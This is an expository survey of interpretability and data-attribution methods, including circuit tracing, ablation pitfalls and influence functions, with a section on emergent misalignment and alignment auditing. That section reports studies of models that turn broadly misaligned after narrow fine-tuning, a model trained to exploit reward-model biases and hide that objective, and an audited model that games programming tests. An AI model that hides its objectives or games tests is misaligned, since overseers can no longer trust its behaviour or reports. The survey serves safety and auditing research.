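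A property can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary, and the answer can depend on the threshold even for one photograph. Suppose Model A flags any photograph that scores above 0.5. A photograph of an irregular lesion beside a ruler scores 4. It would score 1 without the ruler and 3 without the irregular border, so neither property is necessary for the flag. Each is sufficient, because adding either to a photograph with neither gives a score above 0.5. If we raise the threshold to 2, the ruler becomes necessary and remains sufficient, while the border is neither necessary nor sufficient.

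Munigety removed sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 that responded to particular names. Removing one lowered the right name's advantage by about 0.7, compared with an average advantage of 3.73, so the features contributed to the answer. But they were not necessary for it, because the model still chose the right name in 98% of the sentences after Munigety removed 15 such features at once.

An ablation can also fail to change the answer because another component takes over. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier examples. In GPT-2, some "backup" heads are largely inactive in the name task until researchers remove the main heads. Other researchers saw later layers compensate for removed ones and called this the hydra effect. A model may therefore normally use a component even if removing it doesn't change the answer. A backup head that becomes important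 in the damaged model can also have contributed little to the original answer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining several tests. The evidence is strong if patching a component restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the results hold for new examples.

### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. Suppose we take only the toy network's second activation from a smooth-bordered photograph without a ruler and patch it into the network's run on a smooth-bordered photograph with one. The activations in that run change from (1, −1) to (1, 0), a combination that none of the four kinds of photograph produces. Model B's score rises from 0 to 1, so Model B seems to respond to the ruler, although the presence of a ruler in a photograph never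 affects its score.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a similar problem in a small Qwen model that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on reworded and new questions, so the group passed the usual checks. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed this constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about a particular capital.

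A stronger intervention can activate a part of the network that is otherwise inactive. Suppose we add a unit to Model B with activation max(0, −h₂ − 1), and add three times its value to the melanoma score. In photographs, h₂ is never below −1, so this unit stays at zero and the model still ignores rulers. But if we add twice the ruler direction to the activations for a smooth-bordered photograph without a ruler, they become (2, −2), the unit rises to 1 and the score rises from 0 to 3.

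*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that this can happen without such exaggeration. In its example, the score is the sum of three units, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is zero for all four natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to one input from class B leaves the first two units at zero but raises the third to 0.5, so the answer changes to A through a unit that no natural input activates.

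Makelov and colleagues had described such dormant pathways earlier, and Wu and colleagues disputed how common they are in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Switching them off again showed which interventions had depended on them.

Measuring how far the changed activations are from ordinary ones can fail to reveal a misleading intervention. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. They scored 0.21–0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones.

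Liu and Chen's own test keeps each neuron in the later layers within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The score was 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When only the combination of values was unusual, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version helped in some but not all of these cases.

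Searching for an intervention that changes the answer makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen searched with a common method that trains a direction to change the answer. In 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task, most of the decision came from planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In an unmodified Qwen model, about 30% did on a grammar task when they barred the search from the directions that normally carry the information. These results suggest that ordinary patching rarely goes wrong in this way, though the check could have missed pathways that kept every neuron in range.

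*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions within a set tolerance and the model was trained to handle the states those interventions produce. For example, if a test hides part of the context, the model should have seen contexts with hidden parts during training. Most of the interventions described here would fail the second condition because developers rarely train models on altered activations.

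### From single components to a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic for drawing the circuit behind a model's next word on one prompt:

1. **Build a replacement model.** Between its attention layers, a language model has MLP layers, which process the information at each word. The researchers train a dictionary of features to predict the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few features at a time, but these features stand in for the computation instead of describing its result. Each one reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.
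2. **Fit it to the prompt.** They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each word receives from every other word. They also add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. On this prompt, the replacement now matches the original exactly.
3. **Draw the attribution graph.** Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An edge is the source's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. With attention fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its input.
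4. **Prune the graph.** They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
5. **Label the features.** They inspect texts that activate each feature and group similar ones by hand.
6. **Intervene in the original model.** They suppress or add groups of features and compare the effects with those the graph predicts.

For an irregular lesion beside a ruler, a graph of the toy network's Model A would have an edge with a value of 1 from the border to the score and an edge with a value of 3 from the ruler to the score. In Model B's graph, those values would be 2 and 0.

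Pruning uses each source's share of its target's input, ignoring signs. In Model A, these shares are 25% and 75%. Influence along a longer path is the product of the shares, so a feature that supplied half of the ruler feature's input would have an influence of 37.5% on the score. If S is the table of all direct shares, then

total influence = S + S² + S³ + …

where S² covers paths with two steps, S³ those with three, and so on. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and leaves one edge in 500.

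### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or simply have learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated features for saying the name of a capital. Both paths led to features for saying "Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

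In the original model, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most persuasive test, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and added the "California" features from a second prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A fixed association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the later computation must have been able to use the state as an intermediate step. The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came from this step and how much from the fixed association.

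Some of the agreement between a graph and its tests is automatic, because Lindsey and colleagues hold part of the network at precomputed values during an intervention, which guarantees certain direct effects. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence. They also often go further than removing a feature and push it to a negative value, which it never normally has.

In an arithmetic example from Ameisen and colleagues, the predictions only partly held. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the sum's last digit and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

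### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One difficulty is that the replacement model doesn't fully reproduce the original. Without prompt-specific corrections, the best replacement for a small research model predicted the same next word as the original in only half of the test cases. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The rest came from error nodes, which have no explanation. When Claude received a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

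The graphs also take attention patterns as given. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected which option the model attended to. The graphs also omit inactive features, although an answer may depend on one feature suppressing another. For example, features for familiar names switch off Claude's features for being unable to answer.

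Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts by removing every feature in turn. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. But although the replacement model and the original responded similarly to the same change one layer later, their responses diverged substantially over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains.

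Researchers have since addressed some of these gaps. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and add them to the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) automates the labelling. It builds graphs from a model's own neurons, groups them, and has a language model describe each group based on what activates it and how it affects the output. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1 and checks the graphs by removing features from the original model.

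Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing these graphs for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, which hosts the software's interface, published replications by researchers from several organisations.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Different circuits may reproduce the same behaviour equally well. In the earlier case, every melanoma has both an irregular border and a ruler, and every mole has neither. If Model A flags scores above 0.5, either its border pathway or its ruler pathway alone classifies every photograph correctly. The two circuits have nothing in common and give different explanations.

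Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and answered "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs was on. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. A single circuit also allowed several interpretations of what its neurons computed, and more than one algorithm passed a strict test based on interventions.

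In a 2026 ICML paper, Chen and colleagues reported the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that performed the name task with all other connections switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Both chose the right name every time. They also found a circuit with three connections, and after removing any one of these, they could still find other good circuits.

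They argue that these circuits differ from backup heads because they exist side by side in the undamaged model, but their own results complicate this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing, although more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit can perform the task when it runs alone, but not when the first is removed from an otherwise intact model. The loss of the 96 shared connections might explain this, or the remaining connections might interfere. Either way, showing that a circuit is sufficient in isolation doesn't show what the full model normally does.

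Bayat Makou and colleagues give a more reassuring interpretation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a sequence-copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words generally worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Activations were also interchangeable between rare and common words. The researchers conclude that the search had found different versions of one mechanism. As a control, they trained small networks to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

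Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, replies that this doesn't hold when analysts choose different methods. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings for finding GPT-2's circuit for the name task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. Mahale then turned each circuit into a simple statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement located the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common located it in the late layers.

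The circuits' functions also agreed little more than expected by chance (0.015 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), so Mahale rejects the idea that they are versions of one mechanism. Some of the disagreement arises because some settings measure how well the circuit works alone (sufficiency) and others measure how much removing it harms the model (necessity). But when Mahale compared only circuits chosen with the same measure, 59% of pairs still led to different statements. With circuit size held fixed and only location compared, the figure was 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The search therefore finds real structure, but two competent analysts could still report different locations. The study covers one model and one task.

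In a demonstration, the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a Qwen model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz later tested smaller models on similar two-step questions, where the answer to the first step might be Simba, the film's main character, and the final answer Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the values of the neurons in each subset with those from a run on the first step alone.

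| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Replacing 12 random neurons never changed the answer. For the *Lion King* question, replacing 4 of the 12 neurons was enough to change it in the Qwen model, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. Separate subsets were more common when the model had only slightly preferred its original answer, as one would expect, since a smaller push is then enough. Yavuz noticed this pattern after seeing some of the results, so it needs testing on new questions.

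Copying the neurons' values from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the right answer's lead, so part of the effect came from disrupting the original answer rather than from introducing the name "Simba".

Whether the alternatives matter depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and require only one that predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. A developer who wants to suppress a behaviour can use any circuit that does so reliably. But an explanation of a particular decision should rule out the alternatives, and researchers can sometimes do this by testing new inputs. Model A gives a smooth-bordered mole beside a ruler a score of 3, which the border pathway alone does not reproduce. It gives an irregular lesion without a ruler a score of 1, which the ruler pathway alone does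 not reproduce. Only the two pathways together match Model A on all four kinds of photograph.

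## What is gained by examining one behaviour at all three levels?

Testing a model on new inputs can show that a proposed circuit is incomplete, but it can't show which training examples produced the circuit or whether a person would recognise what it represents. Answering those questions requires evidence from the training data and the model's learned concepts. Researchers have studied one behaviour, emergent misalignment, closely enough at all three levels to compare the results.

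In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples had security flaws too, so counting flaws in the training data would not have predicted which models would misbehave.

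### Which examples drive it

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) have since produced the same effect with bad advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and how to put out a pan of burning oil. Another language model, acting as judge, rated more than 95% of the answers acceptable before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the judge rated about 45% misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human values.

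The researchers used EK-FAC to estimate which examples pushed the model towards misaligned answers and away from aligned ones. They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. For each ranking, they removed 20% of the examples and retrained the model 12 times.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
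| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Training on a random 5% of the bad-advice examples, about 300, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. But the examples didn't contribute equally, and with selected sets of that size the misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%. Some of these differences arise because the model learns the narrow task better from some examples than from others. After training on the least influential fifth, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on everything.

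These results help to explain why, in Rosser and Lee's experiment with risky financial advice, a probe reduced misalignment far more than EK-FAC although it removed only slightly more of the bad examples. If a few hundred bad examples are enough to cause misalignment and some have much more effect than others, the share removed is a poor predictor of how much misalignment will fall. It remains unclear why EK-FAC worked so badly in that experiment and fairly well in this one.

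The most influential examples also differed between models. For car advice, rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's ranking generally worked less well than using OLMo's own.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some training examples contributed more to misalignment than others. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but choosing examples by these properties changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. In subliminal learning, a reader can't see anything in the training data that would explain the behaviour. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on lists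 of numbers from a model trained on insecure code could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

### A villain in the activations

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies the problem through the model's internal representations. The researchers steered a model along sparse-autoencoder features to see which made it misaligned. The feature with the strongest effect activated most on pretraining documents that quoted morally questionable characters. Among prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, it activated most on those that give the assistant a different character. The researchers therefore called it the "toxic persona" feature.

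Narrow training may have broad effects because a model trained on a lot of fiction already represents characters who give bad advice, and such characters usually behave badly in other ways too. Fine-tuning can make bad career advice more likely by strengthening the whole character. Paulo and colleagues mention a harmless parallel, in which models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century later reasoned as if they lived in it.

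Changing such features while the model runs can raise or lower misalignment. This is better evidence than a feature's label, which comes from reading the texts that activate the feature. The changes don't eliminate misalignment, though, so the persona is probably not the whole explanation.

### From a direction back to the data

If a direction carries the trait, one can ask which training examples strengthened it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI and its collaborators, change one term of the influence function to answer this. The usual formula multiplies an example's gradient g, after the curvature correction, by the gradient of a query's loss. Concept Influence uses the gradient of the concept's strength instead. If v is the concept's direction and h(x) are the activations for a test input x, let c be the gradient of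 v·h(x) with respect to the parameters. Then

change in concept strength on removal ≈ (1/n) c·H⁻¹g

A negative result means that the example strengthened the concept.

Suppose one training step adjusts the hidden layer of the toy network, where a ruler adds (1, −1) to the activations. The step has size 0.1 and raises the score of an irregular melanoma beside a ruler. It changes the ruler's contribution in proportion to the output weights, giving (1.2, −1.1) in Model A and (1.1, −0.9) in Model B. The melanoma score of a smooth-bordered mole beside a ruler then also rises, by 0.5 in Model A and 0.2 in Model B. The strength along the ruler direction (1, −1) rises from 2 to 2.3 in Model A but stays at 2 in Model B.

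Attribution to the concept therefore shows that the photograph strengthened Model A's ruler direction. But it misses the change in Model B, where the ruler now raises the score by acting like an irregular border, because the formula can only detect changes along the direction the analyst supplies.

Kowal and colleagues designed Concept Influence to avoid matches based on wording. In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The training examples that ordinary influence functions ranked highest had themes such as legal terms and tax relief. When Concept Influence was used with a direction for "evil", the main themes of the top-ranked examples were slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

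To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained offensive opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another model rate the answers for evil or for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. On the insecure code dataset, training on all the examples gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the highest-ranked examples gave about 10.

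Concept Influence is no faster than the standard method. The speed gain comes from two approximations, which the researchers derive from it by ignoring curvature and most of the gradient calculation:

| Method | Quantity measured for each training example | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on an output | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the strength of v | 1,170 |
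| Projection difference | v·(activations for the training response − activations for the model's own response) | 142 |
| Vector filter | v·(activations for the training response) | 57 |

These times exclude the inverse Hessian, which the two slow methods also need. The vector filter is about 20 times faster than either, but it measures whether a text expresses the trait rather than whether training on it would teach the trait. This matters when the training data and the resulting behaviour are very different. On the mathematics dataset, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. Wrong sums presumably don't activate an "evil" direction much, even if training on many of them makes the model behave worse.

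When the data resemble the behaviour, the fast method can be enough. Kowal and colleagues trained a Qwen model on conversations written by volunteers, about 2–3% of which were toxic. This raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but with an evil score of 0.8.

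### The training origin of a component

Researchers can also study which training data shaped a particular part of a network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaces the query's loss in the influence function with a score for how well a component performs its task, and restricts the gradients and curvature to that component's parameters.

One study looked for the training texts that most influenced induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B". The most influential texts were highly repetitive, and included computer markup, code and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

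The researchers then retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, starting from the stage of training when these heads form. Deleting the influential texts, at most 10% of the data, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random texts had little effect. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the heads, which supports a causal link, although repetitive text might also improve that ability in other ways.

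The influential texts affected how quickly the heads formed, but Chen and colleagues go too far in describing them as necessary. The heads eventually became about equally effective with or without those texts, and they kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples during the critical period. The ability to form the heads came from the data as a whole. The method also ignores indirect effects, such as data that improve an earlier head that an induction head depends on.

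In principle, the same method could show which pretraining documents formed the toxic persona feature. But Chen and colleagues have only preliminary examples for sparse-autoencoder features, and they have not tested these by retraining. Nobody has yet traced emergent misalignment from pretraining documents through the persona to a harmful answer.

### An auditing game

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic tested whether access to a model's training data and internals helps people find a problem they don't know about. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on information about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases for higher scores and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective.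 The three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

The interviewed researchers described two techniques that worked. One used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the model pursued its secret objective. The other needed only the model's text. When the researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, it sometimes revealed the objective, because they had trained only the assistant to hide it.

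The successful teams had both weights and data, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. A later experiment suggests that both helped. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game and won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers ran many agents and combined their findings. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning. But the audited model had trained on documents that described its biases in plain words, whereas an auditor searching the data behind emergent misalignment would find bad code or bad advice and no description of a villain.

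In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama. After they trained it to hide its objective, it almost never confessed when they had it write the user's messages. But they found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the training documents about the biases. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. The researchers already knew the objective, so it is unclear whether an auditor without that knowledge would have recognised the feature's significance.

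A larger test gives a less favourable picture of internal tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent could chat with each model and use one additional tool, then had ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. In the three best tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

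| Additional tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper's prompts, continued as plain text | 58.0% |
| Helper's prompts, continued as the user | 53.2% |
| Helper's prompts, with the start of the reply supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that used activations helped only on some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The agent also missed good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

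AuditBench shows that a tool can reveal relevant information without helping the investigator reach the right conclusion, at least when the investigator is a fairly small model (Claude Haiku 4.5). This doesn't contradict the earlier result about training data, because none of AuditBench's tools searched the training data.

### One problem or three?

Zhang and colleagues propose treating attribution to inputs, training data and components as one problem. Each method scores items, such as image patches, training examples or neurons, by how much they affect an output. Researchers can remove an item and measure the change, estimate that change with a gradient, or fit a simple formula to the results of many removals.

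The toy network shows how far this goes. Different changes have these effects on the score of a smooth-bordered mole beside a ruler:

| Change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ruler from the picture | −3 | 0 |
| Set the first activation to zero | −2 | −1 |
| Set the second activation to zero | −1 | +1 |
| One training step on an irregular melanoma beside a ruler, adjusting only the output weights | +0.2 | +0.2 |

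The effects of the two activations add up to the effect of the ruler, because the network is linear and a smooth-bordered photograph without a ruler has zero activations. This may not hold in a real network, where one component can compensate for another. The effect of the training step isn't related to the other rows in this way, because it concerns a different model with new weights. Sharing one definition of attribution therefore doesn't let us calculate one kind of score from another.

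The proposal is more useful as a guide to methods. Zhang and colleagues' table of techniques has gaps, such as the lack of component methods that use the Hessian, and they suggest filling them with ideas from the other fields. The proposal also explains why the fields have similar problems. For example, removing one item at a time misses interactions, whether the items are duplicate documents or backup heads. But the strongest mathematical result they cite, that eight methods are versions of one approximation, covers only inputs. They hypothesise that it extends to data and components. Their lists also omit human concepts, and they acknowledge that sparse autoencoders don't fit their three categories of technique.

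Concept Influence and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* link training data to representations more closely. Both keep the influence function but use it to estimate how training data affects a concept's strength or a component's performance, rather than an output. A single calculation then covers both levels, but any error in the curvature or the gradients affects the results at both.

### When agreement is evidence

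Two methods can agree because they share a mistake. The "ruler" vector (2, 0) is misleading because every ruler in its example photographs lay beside an irregular border. Model B ignores rulers, but its sensitivity to this vector is 2. A training step of 0.1 on the hidden layer, using a photograph of an irregular melanoma with no ruler beside it, changes the activations for another such photograph from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1). The strength along the vector rises from 4 × ½ = 2 to 2.2. The concept score therefore suggests that Model B uses rulers, and the data attribution suggests that it learned this from a photograph without one. With the correct vector, (1, −1), the sensitivity and the change in strength are both zero.

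The same problem can arise with real models. If a vector filter selects training texts because they activate an "evil" direction, the texts' looking evil is not independent evidence for the explanation. Paulo and colleagues used one language model both to score the answers from which they calculated influence and to judge the retrained models. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of a second judge, and the results were similar when they calculated influence from only half of the test questions. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on one judge or on particular questions, but two language models may still apply similar criteria for what counts as misaligned.

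Retraining is a stronger check because the prediction can fail, even if the ranking came from the same direction as the explanation. The vector filter, for example, failed on the mathematics dataset. However, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a change to the data can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. They discuss an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a small language model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%, partly because the scores also reflected common function words and unusual tokens in harmless text. After the researchers corrected for this and penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

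The best evidence for a link between levels comes from changing one while holding another fixed. Paulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned models on a narrow task while removing chosen concept directions from the activations. The models still learned the task but showed less misaligned behaviour outside it. One could not predict this difference from the training examples alone, because removing the directions changed what the models learned from them.
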